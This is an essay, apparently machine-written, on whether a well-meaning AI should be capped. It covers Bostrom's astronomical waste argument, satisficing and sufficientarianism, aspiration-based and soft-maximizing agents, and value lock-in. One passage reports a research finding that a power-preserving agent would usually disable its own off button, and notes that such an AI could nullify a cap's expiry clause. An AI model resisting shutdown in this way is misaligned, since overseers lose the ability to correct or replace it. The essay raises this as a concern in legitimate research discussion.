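# Astronomical Waste as an Objection to Limiting the Good an AI Does

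## What a capped benefactor AI is and why anyone would want one

Astronomical waste is a term from moral philosophy for the value humanity loses when resources that could support vast numbers of good lives go unused, either temporarily or permanently. The universe contains enough matter and energy for far more people than have lived so far, and on some views of value, the loss of those possible lives outweighs every ordinary misfortune. If people could build an AI able and willing to improve human lives on a very large scale, should it do as much good as it can, or help up to a limit and then stop? Several writers have given reasons for a limit. The objection from astronomical waste is that the limit would lose more value than it could protect.

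An AI of this sort is a *benefactor AI*, and a *cap* is a deliberate limit that keeps it from doing all the good it could. The benefactor means well, so whether to cap it is a separate question from how to restrain a hostile machine. It is also separate from how to cope with a weak one. A doctor, for example, has a cap only if she can cure a disease and holds back.

### Kinds of cap

A *welfare cap* limits how well off the AI makes each person. The AI might secure health, comfort and leisure for everybody but not engineer states of bliss beyond them. A *scale cap* limits how large a civilisation the AI builds, so it might look after the Earth and leave other stars alone. A *speed cap* slows the same improvements so that people have time to get used to each one before the next. The AI might also help only when asked. For example, it might design a vaccine when a health ministry requests one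 and otherwise leave the ministry to its work. This rule doesn't limit the total amount of help the AI gives, since people may ask for a great deal.

Something can break one of these limits without breaking another. A cure for ageing could break a strict welfare cap even if the population never grew, but a scale cap might allow it. Any of these limits can be a *temporary cap*, which people can and will lift later, or a *permanent cap*, which nobody ever lifts. An AI that stops at the edge of the solar system limits only itself if people may still build their own ships. If it stops those ships too, it limits everybody, which needs much more justification.

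In *Better Futures* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe a future they call *common-sense utopia*. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, roughly twelve times as many as now. They are extremely happy, live on Earth or beyond it as they choose, and may do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science advances without endangering the world, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether someone who cares mainly about abundance and freedom should be satisfied with this future, and they doubt that it comes close to the best one available. They didn't propose it as a plan for an AI, but it is a fair test of a cap because it is about as much as anyone could expect a capped benefactor to deliver before leaving people to themselves.

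### Good enough, and enough

An agent *maximizes* when it picks the option that scores best. The main alternative is *satisficing*, which the economist Herbert Simon named in 1956. He argued that real creatures lack the information and computing power to find the best option, so they set an aspiration level and take an option that reaches it. Moral philosophers took up a stronger version in the 1980s, when Michael Slote argued that a person may reasonably turn down something she knows to be better because what she has is good enough. In his example, a fairy-tale hero who is granted one wish asks only that his family live in comfort. Philip Pettit, in reply, doubted that it makes sense to choose the lesser good for no further reason. Simon's argument does not cover an agent that already knows how to do more, so a benefactor AI with a cap needs either Slote's version or a further reason of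 the kind Pettit wanted.

Unlike satisficing, which is a way of choosing, *sufficientarianism* is a view about what is worth caring about. Writing about money in 1987, Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters morally is that each person has enough, and that if everyone did, it would not matter that some had more. A satisficer can stop while admitting that more would be better, but a strict sufficientarian sees no moral loss in stopping once everyone has enough.

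The *total view*, at the other end, is that an outcome is as good as the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. A trillion happy people are then ten times as good as a hundred billion equally happy ones, and more total welfare is always better. Every cap therefore has an *opportunity cost*, the value of the best thing the AI could have done with the resources it left idle.

### Why hold a benefactor back

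People disagree about what makes a life go well, and the disagreement becomes more dangerous as the helper becomes more powerful. Hedonists hold that only the quality of conscious experience counts, objective-list theorists add goods such as knowledge and friendship, and others hold that a life goes well when the person gets what she wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that these theories have similar practical implications today, because money, schooling and health help a person on any of them. That agreement ends once a civilisation can design minds. If a hedonist AI filled the world with "happiness machines", beings in a state of bliss but without autonomy or growth, an objective-list theorist could count almost everything of value as lost. A welfare cap set where the theories still agree would prevent the AI from doing this.

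But stopping there is risky too. If the hedonist is right, a world of striving, friendship and art uses up resources that could have supported far more happiness, and a permanent cap would make that loss permanent. Ignorance about well-being is therefore a reason to wait, but that reason weakens as people learn. MacAskill reaches roughly this conclusion. He thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures look like and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. He would prioritize reaching *viatopia*, his term for a state from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. He adds that this plausibly means very low existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential), room for many moral outlooks, and many futures still open.

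Another argument for a cap is that people should make their own lives, even when someone else could make better ones for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave an early version of it in *Free to Optimize* (2009). He starts from the law, where courts follow precedent so that people can predict rulings and plan around them. The law gives people a setting in which to improve their own futures. Human helpers leave people plenty of room to do this, but a vastly more powerful helper might leave none.

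Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose goal is for you to end up with at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 on your own, so it gives you $250. By one measure you made 99.975 per cent of the money, but by another your effort changed nothing, because the AI would have covered any shortfall. A second AI gives you a flat $1,000,000 and then leaves you alone. It has given you four thousand times as much, but every dollar you earn afterwards adds to your total, and Yudkowsky concludes that it has interfered less with your life.

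That is awkward for a crude welfare cap. The AI with the $250 is the satisficer, topping you up to a level it regards as enough, and it is also the one that takes away your control over the outcome. Yudkowsky objects to the manner of the help and hardly at all to the amount. He tentatively proposes giving people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough to use as they use gravity, and then not meddling further. Such a gift could be enormous. One reader replied that rules good enough for the job might be so complicated that only an intelligence could run them, which would reintroduce the meddling.

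*Amputation of Destiny* (Yudkowsky, 2008) criticizes the Culture, the rich and peaceful society of Iain M. Banks's novels. Its humans live among the Minds, superintelligences that can do everything better than they can, and Yudkowsky objects that the Minds have replaced them as the main characters. He would rather see existing people grow in intelligence at a pace that suits their flourishing and decide later what sort of galaxy to create and who should live in it. This is a temporary speed cap. It exempts people in need of rescue, who should get it as fast as possible, and any defender of caps would do well to include the same exemption. A reader of *Amputation of Destiny* pointed out a weakness in the proposal. Among six billion people, somebody will want to become a Mind at once, and holding her back because the others are not ready is an odd moral stance. An effective speed cap may therefore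 have to limit people as well as the AI.

Another reason to cap an AI is safety. Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, gives the argument in its simplest form in *My lab's small AI safety agenda* (updated 2024). Nobody can specify exactly what welfare is, and welfare theorists still disagree after centuries of trying. A powerful agent can produce a world with very little welfare if it optimizes for something that isn't almost perfectly aligned with it. Heitzig infers that no powerful AI should optimize for any objective. As with exam results and sales targets, a measure can track what we care about reasonably well over the ordinary range but stop tracking it at the extremes, and strong optimization pushes toward the extremes.

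One commenter on Heitzig's agenda argued that the problem is goals that do not match ours, and that a world that is one-tenth paperclips and otherwise full of other things we don't care about is no better than a world of nothing but paperclips. Heitzig answered that people might survive losing a tenth of the world but could not survive losing all of it. He also claims only that giving up optimization is necessary for safety, and grants that it is not sufficient. I think any version of this argument applies to a benefactor AI only to the extent that the AI has good intentions but no exact measure of the good, which is the case for now.

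Finally, some changes are irreversible. In *Amputation of Destiny* Yudkowsky calls the creation of a new kind of sentient mind "a huge and non-undoable act". Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly argue that the initial periods of space settlement would capture essentially all the resources humanity will ever have, and that however people divide them, some moral views are likely to count the result as a catastrophe. Delay keeps the choice open. This is a good reason to be slow in creating new kinds of mind or claiming galaxies, but no reason to be slow in providing clean water. Irreversibility also counts against a permanent cap, since nobody could undo that decision either. In medicine it counts both for and against delay, because patients who die waiting cannot be brought back.

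### Proposals for AI systems

The idea also appears in work on AI. Iason Gabriel's 2020 paper *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, a philosophical study of what goals to give AI systems, names satisficing as an option. Heitzig and his collaborators have written algorithms for it.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes *aspiration-based* agents. Each agent is given a model of its environment, one or more quantities to track, and a set of acceptable values for their expected totals. For example, an agent sent shopping might be told to buy ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges in any mix, at no more than a euro each. The expected totals have to fall inside the set, and the agent gets no credit for going further.

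Suppose the agent tracks a single quantity and its target is an expected total of 10. It first picks an action by any criterion its designers like, and finds that after this action it could reach totals from 12 to 20. If it takes this action, it will aim for 12, the total closest to its target. It then looks for a second action to balance the first, and finds one after which it could reach totals from 0 to 8. If it takes that one, it will aim for 8. Choosing between the two actions with a fair coin gives an expected total of exactly 10. The agent takes the chosen action, adopts the matching target of 12 or 8, and repeats the procedure at the next step. The method guarantees only the average, so a single run can end above or below the original target.

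An ordinary satisficer only has a minimum to meet, so it may still maximize. An aspiration can also set a maximum. Because many courses of action satisfy an aspiration, Dima and colleagues can use the remaining freedom for caution, for instance by favouring actions that stay close to what a human would do, or that keep the agent out of positions where a malfunction could cause widespread disorder. However, an agent told to reach a target may start maximizing its chance of reaching it, which would bring back the dangers of maximizing. In the discussion under his agenda, Heitzig proposes asking for a probability of success well short of certainty.

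The group's more recent work has moved from hitting a target to *soft maximization*, in which the agent takes better-scoring actions more often but doesn't always take the best. The score is human power, meaning how many different goals people could attain if they wanted to. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) judge cautiously that such an objective might be safer than one that aims directly at utility, and they avoid guessing what anyone's actual goals are. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) rebuild the measure from axioms. A person who is certain to attain whichever of eight goals they choose has three bits of power, because it takes three yes-or-no choices to pick one of eight options. Each further bit a person has adds less to the group total, and no one's contribution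 can exceed a fixed ceiling. At one setting of the formula, if three other people start with one bit each, no gain to them could make up for taking away a person's last bit.

Heitzig and Potham keep the maximization soft because the agent's model may be wrong and because their measure will almost certainly miss some important aspect of power. In simple cases they work out on paper, the agent avoids offering people too many options and asks for confirmation before obeying an order. With a human who errs one time in ten, it typically waits for the order and one confirmation. In most versions of another case, it would also disable the button that destroys it, because its destruction would leave the human permanently less able to get things done. That should worry anyone who hopes to revise a cap later by replacing the machine. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the approach,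 which has yet to be tested with real people.

None of this is yet a cap on beneficence. The quantities in an aspiration need not measure anything good. Dima and colleagues say they do not assume that more is always better, and one of their example goals is a cup of tea. An aspiration that measured human welfare and set the target below what the AI could reach would be a welfare cap of sorts. But Heitzig wants the AI to hold back because he expects that an agent maximizing an imperfect measure will tend to do badly by real human welfare, so that holding back gets people more of what they care about. He can therefore answer the astronomical waste objection by saying that the maximizer would have delivered less. A capped benefactor holds back from good that it could safely do, so someone who wants it to stop at common-sense utopia needs a different answer.

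## The astronomical waste argument and the difference between a temporary and a permanent cap

Someone who would stop a safe and capable AI at common-sense utopia has to answer an argument that doesn't depend on AI. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) pointed out that stars are burning now with nobody near them, and that once their energy has dispersed it can't support anyone. Each year of delay before a civilisation can use that energy therefore loses some of the good it could have done, and Bostrom tried to estimate how much.

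### The arithmetic of delay

Bostrom counted only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and took it to have about 10¹³ stars. He used estimates from the literature on nanotechnology and computing that machinery around one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that a human brain performs 10¹⁷ or fewer. One star could therefore run 10²⁵ simulated minds at once, and the supercluster could run 10³⁸. If each mind lives for a century, 10³⁸ potential lives are lost for each century of delay. A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10²⁸ potential lives a second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

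A reader who doubts that a simulation could be a person can count only biological humans. If ten billion of them could live around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and over 10¹³ (ten trillion) potential lives would be lost for every second of delay.

Bostrom meant these as low estimates. He set aside a published figure of 10⁴⁶ lives a century because it assumed that a civilisation could use all the lost energy, which no known technology comes close to doing. He also left out the rest of the universe, partly because somebody else is more likely to settle part of a larger region first, and whatever they settled would not be wasted if humans never reached it. The argument requires only that the lives be worth living, and the exact numbers hardly matter to it. If the biological estimate were a million times too high, the loss would still be ten million lives a second.

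People now use the phrase more loosely than he did. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, notes that writers often mean the cost of never expanding at all, for instance because an asteroid has killed everyone. The difference matters for caps because a temporary cap delays expansion, whereas a permanent one may prevent it.

### The objection in six premises

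Bostrom was not discussing helpers that hold back. Turning his estimate into an objection to a cap takes six premises:

1. A benefactor AI without a cap could bring about vastly more good than one with a cap.
2. Value adds up, so that each further good life adds its full worth however many there are already.
3. A good life counts for as much if it comes later.
4. Lives that would otherwise never begin count too, and failing to create them is a loss.
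5. Expected value ranks the options. To find it, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results.
6. A loss as large as this makes it wrong to choose the cap.

It follows that nobody should cap the AI. Bostrom himself states premises 2 and 3 as conditions, and he thinks neither has to hold strictly. His conclusion still holds if only some significant part of what matters adds up, and it still holds with a certain amount of discounting. It also doesn't depend on a utilitarian account of welfare, since someone who cares about friendship, character or beauty can make the same argument with those goods in place of happiness. Premise 6 moves from what is better to what is right. Utilitarians accept this step automatically because they think the right act is whichever one has the best results, but most other people don't accept it automatically.

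Later sections test four of the premises: premise 2 in "Whether value keeps adding up as the future grows," premise 3 in "Whether later benefits count for less," premise 4 in "Whether people who would never exist lose anything," and premise 6 in "Whether a great loss of value makes the cap wrong." Premises 1 and 5 supply the numbers, which are very different for delay and for permanent loss.

### Why Bostrom put safety before speed

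On these premises, haste looks like the most important thing in the world. Settling the supercluster one second earlier would add more than 10²⁹ lives, and Bostrom remarks that few philanthropic causes could match that. He nevertheless concluded that safety matters more. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today could realistically change the date of settlement by years or decades. Even a slight change in the chance of settling the stars at all therefore outweighs a change in when it happens. He calculated that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. (His advice is different for someone who cares only about people who exist already, as "What a cap would cost people already alive" explains.)

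The figure assumes a horizon of about a billion years. If value accrues steadily over that time, ten million years account for one per cent of it, so raising the chance of getting all of it by one percentage point would offset a delay of about ten million years. The exact break-even delay is slightly longer, because delay loses nothing if humanity fails anyway. If the chance of success rises from 80 to 81 per cent, for example, a delay of about 12 million years would cancel the gain. The break-even delay grows in proportion to the horizon.

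Cosmology gives a similar result. As space expands, distant galaxies move beyond the reach of even a light signal sent from Earth. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Toby Ord (2021) estimates that we lose about three of the 20 billion galaxies still within reach each year, or roughly one part in five billion of the reachable volume. A delay of 10 million years loses about 0.2 per cent, 100 million years about 2 per cent, and a billion years about 20 per cent. After some 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our own Local Group would remain within reach.

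Ord sees little reason to hurry. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the speed of spacecraft, the chance of surviving until they leave, or the quality of what people do when they arrive, by one part in five billion. His estimate assumes that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, as the standard model predicts, and it leaves out the fuel that stars burn in the meantime. With a billion-year horizon, the loss would be larger, at one part in a billion for each year of delay. But the smallest stars burn for trillions of years, and Ord thinks that most of the lives a civilisation could support would come after the galaxies have drifted out of each other's reach. If he is right, the loss from a short delay may be even smaller than he estimates.

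The ten trillion lives lost for each second of delay are a tiny fraction of what is at stake. The number is so high only because the future could be so large, and a larger future raises the value of reaching it safely in the same proportion as it raises the loss from waiting.

### Break-even sums for two caps

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real probabilities. Suppose an uncapped AI secures humanity's future with probability 0.8, and everything of value disappears otherwise. If the secured future has a value of 1, going ahead without a cap has an expected value of 0.8.

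A temporary cap lasting 100 years out of a billion gives up one ten-millionth of the future, even if the capped century itself is worth nothing. If the cap raises the probability of success to *p*, its expected value is *p* × 0.9999999. This exceeds 0.8 once *p* passes 0.80000008, so the century has to improve humanity's chances by about 8 in 100 million. At Ord's rate of loss, an improvement of less than 2 in 100 million would be enough.

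Now suppose a permanent cap raises the probability of success to 0.95 and keeps a share *k* of the value an uncapped future would have had. Its expected value is 0.95 × *k*, which exceeds 0.8 only if *k* is above about 0.84. Even if the cap made success certain, *k* would have to be above 0.8.

The threshold is the ratio of the two probabilities, so it falls if the uncapped AI is more dangerous. If that AI had only a 10 per cent chance of securing the future, a permanent cap that raised the chance to 95 per cent would be better than no cap if it kept more than about a tenth of the value. But a temporary cap might provide the same safety and then end. Anyone who prefers a permanent cap has to believe that lifting it at any time would bring the danger back, however much people had learned by then. Heitzig's worry about optimizing an imperfect measure could support that belief only if no measure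 will ever be good enough.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, contains a political example with the same structure. In it, small terrorist groups have acquired weapons that could kill everyone, and a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. The government would also make civilisation more uniform and authoritarian, which would reduce its value by 5 per cent at all future times. The expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. Bostrom's rule that utilitarians should minimize existential risk favours having the government, although that is the worse option.

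The paper avoids this mistake by splitting the effect of a choice in two. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if people avoid it, with *b* marking the baseline and *x* the action under consideration. The gain from *x* is

(*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b).

The part before the plus sign measures the change in safety, and the rest measures the change in how good a safe future is. If a permanent cap raises the probability of a safe future from 0.8 to 0.95 but halves its value, safety adds 0.15 and the lower value subtracts 0.475, so the gain in safety alone does not justify the cap.

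The quality of the future can also count in favour of a cap. MacAskill thinks that humanity's chance of surviving this century is above 80 per cent, but that a surviving civilisation should expect less than a tenth of the value of the best feasible future. On those figures, raising the tenth to an eighth would do as much good as removing every risk of catastrophe. A hundred-year pause could therefore be worthwhile even if it made no one safer, provided it led to slightly better decisions about what to build. A permanent cap also seems to lose less if the future without it would be mediocre, because *k* is relative to what people would actually have done without the cap, not to the best feasible future. Even then, the cap would have to preserve much of the value that people would have achieved without it.

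### What a permanent cap would keep

A permanent scale cap would leave a civilisation with almost none of the power it could otherwise use. Ord estimates the power available to a civilisation that uses all the sunlight reaching Earth, all the light of the Sun, all the light of the Milky Way, or all the light of the galaxies still within reach. Dividing each figure by the one for the reachable galaxies gives the share of the total power that a civilisation of that size would have.

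| Where expansion stops | Power in watts | Share of the reachable total |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| The solar system | 4 × 10²⁶ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |
| All reachable galaxies | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 1 |

If the number of good lives is proportional to energy, even a cap that allowed people a whole galaxy would keep only about a billionth of the value, whereas the example above required 84 per cent. Common-sense utopia has a hundred billion inhabitants, or one for every trillion biological humans in Bostrom's estimate for the supercluster. No plausible gain in safety could make up for losses this large, so anyone who defends a permanent cap of this kind must reject one of the other premises.

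A permanent welfare cap without a scale cap is harder to judge. It would pass the same test if it let people reach more than 84 per cent of the average welfare they could have had. Health, comfort and freedom might be enough to reach that level. But if advanced minds could have lives ten times as good as a happy human life, a cap at the happy human level would allow only a tenth of the possible welfare.

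A permanent cap on how fast an AI makes improvements can sacrifice very little. If the AI always takes twice as long as it needs to, and the improvements would otherwise have taken a thousand years, people get all of them at most a thousand years late and lose at most a millionth of a billion-year future. A permanent cap on the speed of travel between galaxies would sacrifice far more, because the destinations are receding. The volume a ship can reach grows with the cube of its speed, so permanently halving the top speed would make seven-eighths of the otherwise reachable galaxies inaccessible.

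The loss also depends heavily on whether the cap binds people as well as the AI. If people remained free to build their own ships and needed 10,000 years to do so, an AI's permanent refusal to help them leave the solar system would delay civilisation by 10,000 years, a loss of one part in 100,000. The loss becomes astronomical only if the AI also stops the ships, or if people never manage to build them.

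On the total view, a permanent limit on medicine might do little harm, even though it may shorten each person's life by centuries. If nobody ever cures ageing but births replace deaths, just as many people could be alive and well at any given time.

### Whether a permanent cap is itself a catastrophe

Under Bostrom's definition, an existential catastrophe doesn't have to kill anyone. Permanently confining civilisation to the solar system would drastically curtail its potential, even if everyone there enjoyed a common-sense utopia. *Beyond Existential Risk* similarly counts a misaligned AI takeover as a catastrophe if it leads to a future of almost no value, even if the AI conserves humans as we have conserved giant pandas. A benefactor that imposed a cap would treat people far better, but the cap could still be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, which doesn't depend on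 intentions.

This undermines the natural defence of a cap as insurance. In the example above, the uncapped AI brought a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. A permanent cap on the size of civilisation would itself be a catastrophe, and a certain one. A milder permanent cap that reduced the future's value by 5 per cent would hardly count as drastic, but it would still need to provide enough safety to justify that loss.

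In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) asks whether existential catastrophe should be defined by lost potential or by lost expected value. The two definitions can disagree about a permanent cap. Suppose humanity had one chance in a million of surviving without a cap and would almost certainly survive with one that kept a thousandth of the value. The cap would destroy nearly all of humanity's potential but make its expected future almost a thousand times better. It would be absurd to call that a catastrophe merely because people could have achieved more with extraordinary luck. It is harder to defend a cap at the edge of the solar system in this way. That cap would leave only 10⁻²⁰ of the energy, so it would raise expected value only if humanity's chance of success without it were below about 10⁻²⁰. Few people would claim to know that the odds were so bad, though some would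 question a method that depends on such a claim.

### Whether a temporary cap would end

Toby Ord and William MacAskill have advocated a *long reflection*, a period in which humanity, once it had made itself reasonably safe, would work out what to do with its future before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill considers it one possible form of viatopia. A benefactor AI with a temporary cap could look after people while they reflected. By reflecting for 10,000 years, humanity would lose one part in 100,000 of a billion-year future, or about two parts in a million at Ord's rate.

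All this assumes that the cap ends. Suppose a 100-year cap has a one per cent chance of becoming permanent, and a permanent cap would keep almost none of the value. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so the expected loss from permanence is 100,000 times the loss from the century of delay. To offset that risk, the cap would have to raise the probability of success from 0.8 to about 0.808. Defenders of a temporary cap should therefore worry much more about whether anyone will be able to lift it than about how long it is meant to last.

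A cap that binds everybody needs an enforcer. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, makes this point against MacAskill, who wants civilisation to have enough central power to stop change for a while and limit competition between values. Whoever had that power could use it to stay in charge. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) himself calls this danger *lock-in escape velocity*, meaning that a short period of entrenchment can turn into a longer one. For instance, a council that controlled a cap for 20 years might use that time to choose its successors and improve its surveillance. That could secure it another 50 years, which it could use in the same way.

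The AI could make a cap more likely to become permanent by enforcing it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill includes institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence among the developments that could make today's decisions last for an extremely long time. A benefactor AI that policed its own cap would be one such institution, and unlike human enforcers, it might never die, retire or change its mind. MacAskill also mentions immortal people and the widespread settlement of space, though he says in a summary, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, that he is not very confident such events will happen.

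A temporary cap can also do permanent damage. If the benefactor holds back from space while somebody less well-meaning expands into it, the resources may be gone by the time the cap ends. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) warns that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could seize the unclaimed resources of the solar system, outgrow its rivals and become permanently dominant without fighting anyone. A cap on the benefactor alone would make that easier.

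MacAskill, who also wrote that essay, recommends that major new laws and institutions explicitly lapse after a fixed period unless people renew them. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who told James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. A more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders began with interim agreements, started to negotiate permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms made countries other than the United States more willing to join. A temporary cap could likewise win support from people who would never accept a permanent one.

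Forethought suggests that a law might expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a set number of calendar years, which makes sense if AI could fit centuries of thought into a decade. A restriction could also take effect only when necessary, for example once the space economy reached one per cent of the size of Earth's.

An expiry date helps most if the cap ends by default. If ending the cap takes a new agreement, anyone who benefits from the cap can block it, whereas a cap that lapses needs active support to continue. The AI also has to obey the rule. The agent that Heitzig and Potham studied would usually disable the button that destroys it, and an AI with a similar attitude to its cap could make an expiry clause useless.

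Political rivalry makes it harder still. MacAskill would like to slow the *intelligence explosion*, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, to give people more time to react. But if either the United States or China slowed down, the other might not. He is cautiously optimistic, because the leaders of both countries have reason to fear sudden upheaval and each would probably catch the other cheating. Another possibility in Forethought's essay is that one country or coalition gets far enough ahead to slow down without losing its lead. He admits that this could leave a single extremely powerful body in control and make autocracy more likely. It would make a temporary cap easier to enforce, but might also give that body the power to make the cap permanent.

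### If the danger never goes away

The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the assumption, made in the calculations so far, that humanity either secures its safety permanently or not at all. He argues that if some risk of extinction remains in every century, we should expect a far shorter future than physics allows, and making one century safe does much less good than Bostrom's reasoning suggests.

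Suppose each century is worth *v* if humanity survives it and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + …,

which adds up to *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If the risk is one per cent a century, that is 99 centuries' worth, or about ten thousand years out of a possible billion. Removing all the risk from the coming century, and only from that one, adds exactly *v*, the value of a single century, whatever *r* is. The chance of lasting the whole billion years would be a decimal point followed by more than 43,000 zeros.

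This casts doubt on premise 1, because the good that is physically feasible may be far more than anyone will live to enjoy. Ships travelling at the speed of light could not cross the Milky Way in 10,000 years, and Ord calculates that they would need 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies within range. A permanent ban on leaving the galaxy would therefore sacrifice almost no expected value. Some permanent caps might even increase it. If a cap reduced the risk from 1 per cent a century to 0.1 per cent, civilisation's expected lifespan would be about ten times as long, so the cap would increase expected value if it kept more than a tenth of the value of each century.

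Thorstad's argument makes the stakes smaller, but it also makes temporary caps harder to justify, because a delay takes up a larger share of a shorter future. A century is a hundredth of a 10,000-year future, so to make up for the delay, a 100-year cap would have to raise the probability of success from 0.8 to about 0.808, unless it also reduced the risk in later centuries.

The usual reply is that the risk may fall for good. On the *time of perils* hypothesis, humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer if it gets through. One reason to think so, which Ord gives, is that a civilisation with independent settlements around many stars could survive the loss of any one of them. He doesn't claim that this would remove every danger. War or ideology could spread between settlements that can still reach one another, and over such long periods people's values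 might drift until the original project had failed. The risk would also have to fall very far, to an average of about 2 in 100 million per century, for humanity to have an 80 per cent chance of lasting a billion years.

Yet premise 5 doesn't require anyone to be confident that this will happen. Suppose the hypothesis has one chance in a hundred of being true, and that if it is true humanity lasts a billion years. The expected future is then at least ten million years, a thousand times what a constant one per cent risk would allow. Almost all of that value comes from the one optimistic possibility. Anyone who accepts expected value has to accept this, at least when the probability is as large as one per cent. The problem with much smaller probabilities belongs under premise 2.

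The reply also affects which caps are safe to impose. If independent settlements would end the danger, a permanent scale cap would leave humanity exposed to the continuing risk that Thorstad describes, unless the AI could make Earth just as secure. A long reflection would have the same problem if it began too early. With a one per cent risk of extinction each century, humanity would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a reflection of 10,000 years.

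## Whether value keeps adding up as the future grows

All of these calculations rely on premise 2, that a future with twice as many good lives is twice as good. This premise matters most for a permanent cap on scale. A civilisation confined to the solar system would have only one of the roughly 10²² star systems it could otherwise reach. If value grows in proportion to resources, the cap would lose almost all of the possible value. But if one flourishing solar system already has most of the value of the best possible future, the cap might lose only half, or a tenth.

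Premise 2 is only about how good outcomes are. ("Whether a great loss of value makes the cap wrong" asks what we have to do about it, and whether the claims of many people can outweigh stronger claims from a few.)

### What it means for value to add up

A theory of value is additive if each life contributes an amount that depends only on how well that life goes, and the value of a world is the sum of those amounts. If the people in it have welfare *w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃ and so on, its value is

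*f*(*w*₁) + *f*(*w*₂) + *f*(*w*₃) + …

On the total view, *f*(*w*) is *w*. *Critical-level* theories subtract a constant *c*, so a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above *c*. *Prioritarians* use a curve that flattens out, so a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is. Ten people with welfare 5 are worth 50 on the total view and 30 on a critical-level theory with *c* at 2. On either theory, twenty such people are worth twice as much. Premise 2 therefore doesn't require the total view. A critical-level theorist who thinks the inhabitants of common-sense utopia are well above *c* should regret a scale cap for much the same reason as a total utilitarian.

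Bostrom's argument requires only that some significant part of the good adds up, and he thinks that some mixed views, which combine utilitarian considerations with others, lead to much the same conclusion. Whether they do depends on what "significant" means. Suppose that justice and beauty are worth at most 99 units however far a civilisation spreads, and that the welfare of the people around each star is worth 1 unit. Welfare is then a hundredth of the value of a single solar system but almost all the value of 10²² of them, so a cap would lose about as much as on the total view. Now suppose instead that all the welfare in the largest possible future would be worth 1 unit, while justice and beauty are still worth up to 99. If a small civilisation can be perfectly just and beautiful, the cap loses at most one per cent of the value. Bostrom's argument works only if the additive part is significant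 in the first sense, so that it comes to outweigh the rest as civilisation spreads.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare such losses on a scale based on gambles. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. The best feasible future is what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well (the top one in 10,000 of the ways they might go). A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between extinction and the best feasible future. If common-sense utopia is worth less than 0.5, that coin toss is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

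Many people will find this hard to believe, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that it isn't intuitive. Some of the resistance may come from a separate worry about imposing risk. Extinction would kill everybody alive, and it may be wrong to take that risk on other people's behalf even when the gamble is worth more. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore ask which prospect we should hope for, and leave open which one we should choose.

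### Linear value and long shots

Moorhouse and MacAskill sort theories by how the greatest achievable value grows with the resources a civilisation controls. On *linear* views, it grows in proportion, at least over cosmic distances. Since 20 billion galaxies are within reach, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. They find it very implausible that value grows faster than resources, partly because this would justify a high risk of extinction to settle space slightly sooner. They also set aside views on which value grows more slowly than resources but never reaches a ceiling, because these combine most of the problems of linear views with those of bounded ones.

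On a linear view, the best futures must be large, but they must also use their resources well. The best experiences people have seem far better than most others, and Moorhouse and MacAskill expect ways of using matter to differ similarly, with one arrangement producing more value per unit of energy than any other and most producing almost none. An uncapped AI that settled the galaxies and used them badly would therefore waste most of the value it could have produced. But this does little to justify a cap. If the AI used 10²² star systems only a thousandth as well as the people of common-sense utopia use theirs, the result would still be 10¹⁹ times as good.

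Linear views might count less heavily against a cap in practice if physics allows infinite value to be created. A utilitarian would then try the methods most likely to work first, so the first few star systems could matter far more than the rest. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention this in a footnote without pursuing it. This possibility would favour a cap only if people within the cap were free to research those methods.

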